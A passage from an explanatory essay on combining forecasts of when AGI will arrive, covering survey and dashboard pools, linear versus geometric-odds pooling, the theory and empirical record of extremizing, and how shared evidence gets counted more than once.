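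Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the 2025 survey. AI Digest had recruited most of the 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of AGI. The definition that Epoch AI quotes seems to include robotics, whereas the AI Futures Project mentions only cognitive tasks.

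### Older pools from 2020 to 2023

In 2020, 14 users of the forum LessWrong posted arrival distributions for human-level AI, and the organisers combined them, weighting each forecast by the votes its comment received. The pooled median was June 2047, and the most likely date was November 2033. Individual medians ran from 2030 to after 2100. Votes are an odd weight, because readers vote for comments they find interesting or well argued, or agree with. The users also interpreted the question in different ways, so the pooled date does not forecast one clear event.

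Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on short-term questions, has used more than one rule. In its September 2022 forecasts, Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Dropping them protects the pool from a single near-certain answer. In January 2023, eight members forecast when AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine. Samotsvety (2023) published all eight forecasts along with their ordinary average and the geometric mean of their odds, so it is possible to compare the rules:

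| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |
| Median (calculated from the eight forecasts) | 31% | 65% | 80% |
| Fitted curves, then geometric mean of the odds | 28% | 59% | 89% |

The first three rows are almost the same because the forecasters mostly agreed. The 2022 rule wouldn't have changed much either, since dropping the highest and lowest forecasts for 2030 still gives 30%.

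The last row is David Atkinson's rerun for a review by Epoch AI. He first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, then took the geometric mean of the odds at each date. The second row uses the same pooling rule, so the rise from 82% to 89% in the chance of AGI by 2100 must come from the fitted distributions. A gamma distribution assigns no probability to AGI never arriving, but two of the eight forecasters put the chance that it ever arrives at only 80 to 90%, because a catastrophe might come first. That probably explains at least part of the rise.

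The possibility that AGI never arrives also affected the dates Samotsvety published. The group used quantile averaging, which means it averaged its members' dates at each probability level. Its 90% date of 2164 averages only six answers, because two forecasters doubted that the probability of AGI would ever reach 90% and gave no date. The average therefore leaves out the two people who would have pushed it latest.

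### Epoch AI's two pools

Epoch AI's 2023 review, which used Atkinson's figures, covered ten forecasts, some of AGI and others of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. Epoch AI pooled the five explicit models separately from the five judgments, which came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky.

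Eight Epoch AI staff members set the weights. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and for each judgment, how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to total 1, then averaged them. Among the models, Cotra's "biological anchors" got half the weight. It estimates when developers could afford as much computing power as various biological comparisons suggest AI will need. Davidson's model, which uses the failure to build AGI so far, got 28%. Among the judgments, Samotsvety's got the most weight, 40%.

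| Pool | Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Weighted average of the probabilities | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgments | Weighted geometric mean of the odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch AI chose a different rule for each pool because it treated the models as rival theories and the judgments as considered opinions.

The buyer, whose threshold is a 10% chance by 2030, would have taken her precaution if she trusted the judgments but not if she trusted the models. The pooling rule doesn't explain the difference, because using the geometric mean of the odds for the models too gives about 6% by 2030, still below her threshold.

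Applying the published weights to the five models' probabilities by 2030 (8%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 1%) gives 6.3%, not the published 8%. The difference presumably comes from the gamma curves that Epoch AI fitted to every forecast before pooling.

Epoch AI's combined probability for 2050 depends more on how the models are weighted than on the pooling rule, although Epoch warned that the rule affects its model results more. With the team's weights, averaging the models' probabilities gives 29%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 24%. Using one staff member's weights instead changes the average much more. It rises to about 41% with the weights of the person who trusted biological anchors most, who gave it 83% of the weight, and falls to 16% with those of the person who trusted it least, who gave it 14%. The rule may matter more for very late dates, where the averaged curve doesn't reach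 90% until 3022.

A commenter on the forum version, *Literature review of TAI timelines*, questioned whether averaging makes sense when the models describe different routes to transformative AI. One model forecasts when scientists could emulate a whole human brain on a computer. Brain emulation and machine learning could both succeed, and whichever came first would count as the arrival of transformative AI. A second route can only make early arrival more likely, but including its forecast in a weighted average can lower that probability.

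Another commenter pointed out that the average of the two pools' medians is 2067, and asked how much weight each pool should get. Epoch AI had kept models and judgments in separate pools because it saw the models as a starting point for forming a view, and the judgments as what people believe after considering such models. Averaging the two pools would therefore count the models twice.

### Dashboards that pool the pools

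A dashboard is a web page that collects several forecasts and often combines them into one headline date. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* page describes a well-known example run by Goodheart Labs. The dashboard draws on three Metaculus questions, a play-money market on Manifold and a real-money market on Kalshi. In May 2026, its headline median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043.

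Combining such inputs weights forecasters twice, first within each input and then across inputs. If the dashboard's five inputs counted equally, Metaculus would supply 60% of the total because three of them are Metaculus questions. If the newest 60 forecasters had half the weight on one of those questions, they would have a tenth of the dashboard's total weight. In Epoch AI's pool of judgments, eight Samotsvety members shared 40% of the weight and 738 surveyed researchers shared 8%. If everyone counted equally within their group, each Samotsvety member counted about 460 times as much as each researcher. There might be good reasons for that ratio, but nobody seems to have chosen it.

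If every stage uses the linear pool, the result is another linear pool, and a person's final weight is their weight within the group times the group's weight. With medians, the median of the group medians can differ from the median of all the individuals. Suppose two groups of three people each give probabilities of 10%, 60% and 60%, and a third group gives 10%, 10% and 10%. The groups' medians are 60%, 60% and 10%, so the median of medians is 60%, although five of the nine people said 10%. When one input is a weighted median, another a price and a third an average of curves, no single set of weights describes how much each person counts.

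The same person can also appear more than once. Epoch AI's review included both Cotra's model and Cotra's own forecast, which relies on that model. Epoch AI also lists Cotra in third place in the 2025 AI Digest survey.

Dashboards also mix different events. The Kalshi market gives only the probability that AI passes a Turing test before 2030, so converting it to a median date requires guessing the rest of the distribution. One of the Metaculus questions concerns "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, January 2026) argued for an urgent halt to AGI development because of a 10% chance of AGI that year. The figure seems to come from the lower end of this dashboard's 80% interval. A commenter replied that AI could meet most of these conditions without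 being general or dangerous. The easier milestones make the interval start earlier, so the 10% isn't the probability of any particular event.

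## When should a pooled forecast be made more extreme?

Combining probabilities by taking their mean, their median or the geometric mean of their odds always gives a result between the lowest and the highest of them, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of a patient who has an MRI scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan, another sees only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. All three methods give 90%, although anyone who had seen both reassuring results would be more confident than that.

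*Extremizing* tries to recover this missing confidence by moving a pooled probability further from a baseline. If 80% of such patients are healthy, the baseline is 80%, and two separate results that would each raise the chance to 90% should together raise it to 95.3%.

A pooling rule is *efficient* if it uses all the information that the forecasts reveal. Satopää proved that a rule can't be efficient if its answer falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever the forecasters disagree. This result holds when the forecasters are calibrated, each has a finite amount of information, and they sometimes disagree. Under these conditions, weighted averages, the geometric mean of the odds and, in most realistic cases, the median are inefficient.

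The best combined forecast can still fall inside the range of the individual forecasts on many questions. Satopää gives the example of two people forecasting whether a die has landed on an even number. The first learns only whether it shows a one, and the second only whether it shows a six. If it shows a three, they say 60% and 40%, and the right combined forecast is the plain average, 50%. If it shows a one, they say 0% and 40%, and the right combined forecast is 0%, so averaging gives the wrong answer.

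### Same forecasts, different answers

The forecasts alone don't show how far to extremize. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) describes a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random, and two people each see one toss of it land heads. Each gives a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 4/5 if they saw separate tosses.

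Separate evidence doesn't always justify that large an adjustment. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely. Two people each see a different toss land heads, and each gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who had seen both tosses would give it 3/4. So two forecasts of 2/3 can call for a combined forecast of 67%, 75% or 80%, depending on the evidence behind them.

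### The formula and its baseline

The usual method multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor *d* greater than 1:

extremized log odds = *d* × pooled log odds

This is the same as raising the odds to the power *d*. With *d* = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 88.9% (odds of 8), 20% becomes 11.1%, and 50% stays the same.

Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for making a pooled forecast more extreme. The first is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards the middle. Someone who ought to say 97% can easily be 20 points too low but can't be more than 3 points too high. The pull doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log odds. The second reason applies to all three ways of pooling. Forecasters who know that they have only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, so the pooled forecast is too cautious for a group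 that has more evidence than any one member. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) cites Baron and colleagues' example of a group who all say 60% but use different information. Someone who knew this could be much more confident than 60%.

The simple formula treats 50% as the forecast of a person with no evidence, which is often wrong. Lichtendahl and colleagues take the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is a strong signal of rain, but extremizing around 50% would lower it. They therefore define extremizing as moving away from the baseline, whatever that is. If *b* is the log odds of the baseline, the formula becomes

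extremized log odds = *b* + *d* × (pooled log odds − *b*)

Suppose the baseline chance of rain in Phoenix is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 40%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 6, from 1/9 to 2/3. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by 36, from 1/9 to 4, so the chance of rain is 80%. The formula gives this answer with a factor of 2 and a baseline of 10%, but it gives 31% if the baseline is set to 50%.

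### How large the factor should be

Satopää and colleagues used a simple model to work out how the best factor depends on how much evidence forecasters share. In the model, many small pieces of evidence, some for and some against, together determine whether an event happens, and each forecaster sees some of them. Suppose the baseline probability is 50% and each of two forecasters sees a fifth of the evidence. If they share none of it, the formula gives a typical best factor of about 2.3, on a scale similar to log odds. The factor falls to about 1.4 if they share half of what they see, and to 1.07 if they share nine tenths.

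In this model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve the pool than to worsen it, except in trivial cases, but a large amount may do harm. Satopää and colleagues expect the right extremizing factor to be higher for larger, more expert and more varied groups, and lower when the forecasters work together, use the same resources or face a hard problem.

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor to use when nobody knows the overlap. They imagine that someone chooses a pooling rule, and an opponent then chooses what the experts know so that the rule does as badly as possible. They measure how much the rule reduces the expected squared error, compared with always forecasting the baseline. They then express this as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. With three experts, a plain average guarantees a share of 52.0%, and an extremized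 average guarantees 59.6%. For *k* experts, their factor is

*d* = *k*(√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2) / (*k*² − *k* − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.415 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows.

The factor stays low because it is a compromise. In a simpler problem from the same paper, three experts have evidence that is either all separate or all the same. The right factor would be 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. A factor of *d* loses (3 − *d*)²/9 of the possible improvement in the first case and (*d* − 1)² in the second. At *d* = 1.5 both losses are 25%, and any other factor loses more in one of the two cases.

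The guarantee of 59.6% also requires the experts' evidence to be *substitutes*, which roughly means that each expert's evidence adds less when one already has the others'. (The paper uses a stricter technical version of this condition.) Without some such condition, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, two people might each see their own random digit, 0 or 1, and forecast whether the two digits differ. Each always says 50%, although together they know the answer.

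The earlier card game with a jack, a queen and a king fails the condition for the same reason. Two forecasts of a 50% chance that the third player would win should have combined to 100%, but extremizing around 50% leaves the forecast at 50%. The third player's chance was 1/3 before anyone looked at a card, and extremizing away from 1/3 with a factor of 1.29 gives 55%, which is closer to 100% but still much too low.

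Much of the evidence about AGI probably consists of substitutes, since a second encouraging benchmark result adds less than the first. But some of it may not. For example, an insider who knows what an unreleased model can do and an economist who knows which abilities firms are waiting for could learn more by sharing what they know than either could alone.

Neyman and Roughgarden studied averages of numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of economic growth. Applying their method directly to probabilities can produce impossible values. For example, with a baseline of 50% and a factor of 1.415, an average of 90% becomes 106.6%. Forecasters who use the factor therefore apply it to log odds, which their theorem doesn't cover.

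Neyman has doubts about this because it isn't clear what the baseline means for log odds, and the theorem's measure of success may not be the one that matters for probabilities. Neyman thinks the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data, although choosing it in hindsight makes extremizing look better than it is. Neyman also suspects that forecasts that are close together need less extremizing, because their agreement suggests overlapping evidence.

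### When the baseline is unknown

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies the harder problem in which the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know the baseline. Two experts have separate evidence about an underlying condition that makes an event more or less likely. The paper's rule multiplies each expert's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results. This is the same as multiplying their average log odds by 1.17, which moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. If the underlying condition fully determines the outcome, the best weight is 0.517, which multiplies the average by only 1.03.

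One reason for such small factors is that each forecast already includes the unknown baseline. In an example from the paper, the baseline is 80%, or odds of 4, and two experts each report odds of 8. Multiplying the reported odds gives 64, a probability of 98.5%, but this counts the baseline twice. Each expert's evidence only doubled the odds, so the right answer is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or 94.1%.

Chen and colleagues assume that the two experts' evidence is related only through the underlying condition. If any relationship were possible, the best worst-case guarantee would come from ignoring both experts and always forecasting 50%. For AGI, where both the baseline and the overlap are uncertain, these results give little support for a factor much above 1.

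### When to make a forecast less extreme

Sometimes the pool should move towards the baseline, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call *anti-extremizing*. In one of their examples, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default on a loan. At first, they consider every default rate equally likely, so the baseline is 50%. Each then looks at the records of two past loans. The first expert finds two defaults and says 75%. The right combined forecast depends on what the second expert says and on whether the two looked at any of the same loans:

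| Second expert's forecast | Average of the two | Right answer if all four loans are different | Right answer if one loan is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 83.3% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the second expert has seen one default and one repaid loan. If all four loans are different, the experts have seen three defaults in four loans, and the combined forecast should be further from 50% than the average is. If both experts saw one of the same loans, that loan must be a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they have then seen two defaults in three loans, and the correct forecast is 60%, which is closer to 50% than the average is because the average counts the shared default twice.

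Sharing a loan also reduces the need to extremize in the top row, from 83.3% to 80%. Lichtendahl and colleagues find across their models that as forecasters share more of their evidence, the best forecast becomes less extreme and anti-extremizing is right more often. In one model, anti-extremizing is sometimes right even when forecasters share no evidence.

If everyone has the same evidence, an average may need no correction. In Satopää's example, 787 people at a 1906 country fair looked at the same ox and guessed its weight. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

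Overconfidence is another reason to anti-extremize. The case for extremizing assumes that forecasters are calibrated, but if they are overconfident, the pool may already be too extreme.

### Extremizing a curve of dates

The odds pool in the invented example pools each date separately. Suppose the buyer extremizes it around 50% using Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for three sources, 1.415. The chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 27.7% to 20.4%, the chance by 2040 rises from 65.1% to 70.7%, and the chance of "later than 2060 or never" falls from 11.2% to 5.1%.

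The median date stays the same, because 50% remains 50%, and the curve gets steeper around it. The date at which the old curve reached 17.5% becomes the new 10% date, and the date at which it reached 82.5% becomes the new 90% date. The range between these two dates used to contain 65% of the probability and now contains 80%.

The buyer's precaution is still worth its cost, since 20.4% is above her 10% threshold. But extremizing would have changed her decision if the pooled probability of AGI by 2030 had been between 10% and 17.5%.

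Using a prior of 50% for every date implies that, before seeing any evidence, the forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by tomorrow and the same chance of arriving by 2100. That would require putting half the probability on AGI arriving immediately and the other half on it never arriving, which nobody believes. A 50% prior also makes the pool's 27.7% for 2030 count as evidence against early AGI, although someone with very little evidence would probably have given a much lower figure.

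A baseline for AGI should therefore rise over time. One candidate is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. If we count from 1957, the year after a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, there will have been 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026. The rule gives a chance of *m*/(*m* + 71) that AGI arrives within the next *m* years, which is 5.3% by 2030, 16.5% by 2040 and 32.4% by 2060.

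| Treatment of the invented example | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds pool, not extremized | 27.7% | 65.1% | 88.8% |
| Extremized around 50% at every date | 20.4% | 70.7% | 94.9% |
| Extremized around Laplace's rule, date by date | 45.9% | 82.6% | 96.2% |
| Extremized around Laplace's rule, period by period | 41.9% | 78.7% | 95.8% |

The second and third rows use the same pool and factor, but the chance of AGI by 2030 is more than twice as high in the third. The baseline matters much more here than the choice between the linear and odds pools, which differ by only five points.

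### Curves that fall

A baseline that changes with the date can also make the extremized curve fall over time, which a cumulative probability cannot do. Suppose a pool gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, while the baseline gives 2% and 20%. With a factor of 1.415, the extremized chance is 60% by 2030 but 50% by 2040.

The pool is far above the baseline in 2030, so extremizing raises it a lot. By 2040, the baseline has nearly caught up, so extremizing raises the pool much less. In general, the extremized curve falls between two dates if the baseline's log odds rise more than *d*/(*d* − 1) times as much as the pool's, which is about 3.4 times for a factor of 1.415. A baseline that is the same for every date can't cause this problem but has the strange implication described above.

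One solution is to extremize the probability of each period instead of the cumulative curve:

P(period) = *c* × pooled P(period)^*d* × baseline P(period)^(1 − *d*)

As in the logarithmic pool, *c* rescales the results so that they total 100%. No period can have a negative probability, so the cumulative curve never falls. The last row of the table shows this method applied to the logarithmic pool of the four periods.

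The results depend on how one divides the timeline into periods, as they do in the logarithmic pool. They also depend heavily on the baseline's probability for "later or never", which is 67.6% under Laplace's rule. Most of the sources give much lower figures, which count in the formula as strong evidence that AGI will come by 2060. The formula therefore cuts the pooled probability of "later or never" from 12.7% to 4.2%, although the survey's figure is 40%.

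### What the AGI forecasters would have believed anyway

Ideally, the baseline is what the forecasters would believe based only on the evidence they all share. If the baseline leaves out some of that evidence, extremizing treats it as if each source had discovered it separately. A baseline from Laplace's rule accounts for the 70 years without AGI, but not for the public benchmark results and model releases that every source has seen by 2026.

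Suppose someone who knew only this public evidence would give a 25% chance of AGI by 2030. Extremizing the hypothetical odds pool around that baseline with a factor of 1.415 moves it from 27.7% to 28.8%. If the baseline were 35% instead, the pool would fall to 24.9%. Extremizing should change the pool little if the sources rely mostly on public evidence, because the pool should already be close to the baseline.

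On yes/no questions about many similar events, the share that turned out "yes" can serve as a baseline, but AGI has no such record. An older forecast of the same event can also serve, but only if the sources have since learned different things. A 2023 survey would be a poor baseline for 2026 forecasts, because much of what changed people's minds in between was public news.

A more promising idea is to ask people who have practised making calibrated forecasts but know little about AI, and to tell them not to do much research. Their pooled forecast would be a rough estimate of what public knowledge alone supports. Comparing it with the specialists' forecasts would show how far the two differ, but not whether the specialists had reached their views separately or by reading one another.

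Without such an estimate, it seems better not to extremize a pooled AGI forecast, because the sources share much of their evidence and at least some are probably overconfident. A factor below 1, which would move the pool back towards the baseline, may even be justified. With Laplace's rule as the baseline, a factor of 0.8 lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 27.7% to 20.7%. Extremizing around 50% gives almost the same result, 20.4%, although the two adjustments rest on opposite views of how confident the sources should be.

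## Which pooling rule has done best on questions that have resolved?

The geometric mean of the odds has usually beaten both the average and the median when people forecast yes/no questions, and extremizing it a little has usually helped. The opposite has been true for some pools of AI forecasters. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the forecasters were too cautious or too confident. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

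### Geopolitical tournaments

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Its rule extremizes the geometric mean of the odds, and it beat the average, the median and the ordinary logarithmic pool on the Brier score. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best extremizing factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. A pooled forecast of 70% would become 73% at the low end of that range and 97% at the high end. The factor came from the same data as the scores, which makes extremizing look better than it would on new questions.

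*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examined why pooling helps, using four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thirty days before the outcome, averaging the probabilities of untrained people working alone improved their Brier score by about 0.05. Averaging gained 0.07 by cancelling random errors, but lost 0.02 because the average was too close to 50% and discarded some of the forecasters' information.

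Averaging forecasts on a stretched scale similar to log odds avoided most of that loss. A more complex method, which usually extremized this average, did better still. A prediction market did best of the methods that need no past results, but only one year of the tournament allowed a fair comparison.

These differences nearly vanished among superforecasters, for whom no rule was significantly better than averaging. The extremizing method also did worse than the simpler average when almost all the forecasters were on the same team, because it treated some of their disagreement as separate evidence when most of it was random error.

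Skill made a similar difference in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system that also scored two groups of people on about 500 questions. The general public, with at least 40 answers per question, scored 0.145 using the median and 0.159 using the average. Superforecasters, with about eight answers per question, scored 0.111 and 0.112. Using superforecasters instead of the public therefore improved the score much more than using the median instead of the average.

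### Metaculus questions

The most detailed public comparison covers 899 yes/no Metaculus questions that had resolved by about the end of 2021. Each rule was scored twice, once with equal weights and once with Metaculus's recency weights, which give newer forecasts more weight.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recency weights | Log, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
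| Average of the probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average, extremized by the best factor | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean, extremized by the best factor | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, 50% baseline | 0.126 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
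| The same, 36% baseline | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

An earlier run on 847 questions gave almost the same scores for the first three rules. But it used much the same data and code, so it adds little independent evidence.

Recency weights mattered more than the choice among the first three rules. Adding them to the average improved its Brier score by 0.016, while switching from the average to the geometric mean improved it by 0.008. One reason is that the test used the forecasts standing at the end of each question, when the oldest could be years out of date. In the Good Judgment data, recency weights added little once Satopää and colleagues had corrected the pool's general over- or underconfidence, but those questions stayed open for at most 180 days, so forecasts had less time to become outdated.

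The table also suggests that the geometric mean beat the average mostly because its forecasts are more extreme, which helps when forecasters are too cautious. With recency weights, the geometric mean led by 0.006 on the Brier score and 0.022 on the log score. Extremizing each rule by its best factor shrank these leads to 0.001 and 0.005.

The rules nearly tied in a similar test on the latest 330 questions, by which time Metaculus forecasters had become better calibrated. With recency weights, the geometric mean scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the average 0.094. Their log scores were 0.290, 0.294 and 0.310, respectively.

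Keeping only the best forecasters did not help much either. On 1,033 Metaculus questions with at least 50 forecasters each, the median of the five people with the best records was less accurate than the median of everyone else. Groups of up to 30 did better than the top five but never clearly beat the whole crowd. Even removing the forecasters with the worst records made the median slightly less accurate. The measure of past performance was crude because it also rewarded participation. Still, the result is a reason to give weaker sources less weight instead of dropping them.

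### The dispute over fitted factors

Extremizing looks good in the table, but its supporters and critics disagree about whether it would help on new questions. In the run with 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 improved the recency-weighted geometric mean's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386. A supporter then tried a factor of 1.5, which scored better.

Critics replied that some factor will always improve forecasts in hindsight unless they are perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. A factor fitted to the earlier questions would therefore correct for underconfidence that had mostly disappeared. Critics also noted that Metaculus forecasters can see one another's forecasts, which weakens the case for treating their evidence as independent.

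The supporter expected a community's confidence to change slowly, so that the best extremizing factor for the last 100 questions would probably suit the next 100. When a critic tested this on about 200 questions, the extremized pool was barely ahead.

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor avoids part of this problem, because it depends only on the number of forecasters. It is about 1.72 for 78 people, the median number per question in the earlier run. With a 50% baseline, it did almost exactly as well as the fitted factor. But many of the questions came from the years when forecasters were underconfident, so the test is weak evidence of how the factor would do with calibrated forecasters.

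Changing the baseline to 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", helped further. Nobody could have known this share exactly in advance, but it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

A quirk in the questions can determine which pooling rule scores best. On the 847 questions, the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities, without the usual rescaling, did slightly better than the geometric mean of the odds. It always gives a lower chance of "yes", and Metaculus forecasters had been giving "yes" too much probability. The same rule did much worse when applied to the "no" probabilities. In a later rerun with newer data, its advantage on the "yes" probabilities disappeared.

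### Pools of AI forecasters

The average beat the geometric mean of the odds in a test on AI forecasters whose confidence wasn't justified. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities without letting them search the web. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the average scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better), and the geometric mean did worse than both. Among the ten larger models, the average scored 0.312 and the geometric mean 0.360.

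All three rules did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.250. The models often gave extreme probabilities that turned out wrong, and the geometric mean stayed closer to those extremes than the average did.

Douven also learned weights from 160 older questions, which lowered the score to 0.241, only slightly better than always answering 50%. The learned pool beat the average on 46 of the 94 questions. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so the pool's probability fell when one of them raised its own.

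Some AI systems make forecasts that are too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* describes one that searches the web and then applies a correction equivalent to a form of extremizing. The paper reports that this correction was essential to the system's best results.

When AI models make similar forecasts, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasting, pooled forecasts from its three best models. The median and trimmed mean both scored 0.197, and the geometric mean of the odds scored 0.194. That difference of 0.003 is far smaller than the margin of error, which was more than 0.02.

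*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used newer ForecastBench data to test 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters. It compared each pair's pooled forecast with those of both members and of a third forecaster more accurate than either.

| Rule | Pool at least as good as both members | Pool at least as good as the stronger third forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 66% | 6% |
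| Geometric mean of the odds, equal weights | 61% | 5% |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 96% | 28% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 91% | 7% |

With equal weights, the two rules did about equally well. Learning the weights helped both, but it helped the linear pool far more. The learned weights didn't have to total 1, so they could also correct a general tendency to give probabilities too high or too low. However, Peng and colleagues split the data at random, so related parts of some questions could end up in both the training and the test data. This may have made the learned weights look better than they were.

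Averaging log odds has a clearer advantage when one forecast contains no information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers five runs of the same AI system, one of which fails. If four runs give 95% and the failed run gives 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the log odds gives 91%. The higher figure is an improvement only if the 95% forecasts are justified.

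### Forecasts of dates and quantities

Few tests have compared rules for pooling whole distributions, which is closer to the task of combining AGI forecasts. Quantile averaging did better than the linear pool in Lichtendahl and colleagues' test on economic surveys, but the results for epidemic forecasts are mixed.

Yu and colleagues pooled forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States, made one to four weeks ahead. They scored the forecasts at 23 probability levels with a proper scoring rule. Quantile averaging scored 12% better than the linear pool for the country as a whole, but about 5% worse across all 52 places in the study, mostly individual states.

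The linear pool's 95% intervals had an average width of 706 deaths, compared with 377 for quantile averaging. The linear pool was also less well calibrated at most probability levels, though quantile averaging gave too little probability to very low death counts. The linear pool was more accurate than quantile averaging around and just above the middle of the distribution, but less accurate at the high end. A method that switched gradually between the two beat the linear pool by about 4% across all places, but it needed months of past results to learn where to switch.

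Metaculus also compared its ordinary crowd forecast on AI questions with the retired "Metaculus Prediction", an extremized pool that gave more weight to skilled forecasters. For questions about dates and quantities, it averaged the Brier score over every possible cutoff, such as "by 2026" and "by 2027".

| AI questions | Crowd forecast | Extremized, skill-weighted pool | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
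| 64 yes/no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| 88 questions about dates or quantities | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The extremized pool won on yes/no questions but lost on dates and quantities, where its loss was larger on the log score. A researcher at Metaculus explained that on the questions with the worst scores, the crowd was already overconfident and extremizing made it more so. The pool also used different weights, so extremizing may not explain the whole difference. This is still probably the most relevant warning for AGI forecasts, because it comes from questions about AI that asked for whole distributions.

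### How far the results apply to AGI

Most of these tests used yes/no questions that resolved within months or a few years. Satopää and colleagues looked only at the last 60 days before the outcome. Even within that period, merging forecasters' separate information helped less at longer horizons, probably because people are about equally ignorant of the distant future. For long-range questions, the researchers suggest giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts on the stretched scale. That advice is sensible, but it requires a large extrapolation from 60 days to several decades.

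The Metaculus pools also contained dozens of people answering the same question on the same site, so one odd forecast had little effect. An AGI pool may have only four or five sources, which differ much more. In simulations with ten forecasters, the average and the geometric mean of the odds usually differed by no more than 3 percentage points when most probabilities were between 10% and 90%. The gap reached 18 points when the probabilities ranged from about 1% to 99%. The choice of rule could therefore matter a lot for a few AGI sources even though it makes little difference on Metaculus, especially if one source is nearly certain.

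Some of the benefit of favoring recent forecasts probably carries over to AGI timelines, since news has recently moved those forecasts a long way. But on Metaculus, new forecasts came from much the same kind of people as old ones. In a pool that mixes sources, giving less weight to a 2023 survey of researchers also gives less weight to researchers as a group, so it would be better to survey them again.

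Metaculus forecasters could see their results and took about five years to correct most of their underconfidence. AGI forecasters have had no such feedback on when AGI will arrive, and at least some of them are probably overconfident. The geometric mean's wins are only weak evidence for using it on AGI, because they came mostly from pooling underconfident forecasters.

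## How does shared evidence get counted more than once?

Suppose three people each start with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that AGI arrives by 2030. All three read the same essay, and its argument rightly triples their odds. Each also has some evidence that the other two lack, which multiplies that person's odds by 1.5. Each person's odds are therefore ¼ × 3 × 1.5 = 1.125, so all three report 52.9%.

Someone who had the essay and all three pieces of private evidence would count each of them once and get odds of ¼ × 3 × 1.5³ = 2.53, or 71.7%. But the person pooling the forecasts sees only three reports of 52.9%. If she treats them as independent, she will infer that each source's evidence multiplied the odds by 4.5. She will then get ¼ × 4.5³ = 22.8, or 95.8%, because she has counted the essay three times.

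The table also covers a second case, in which the sources have read the essay but have no private evidence.

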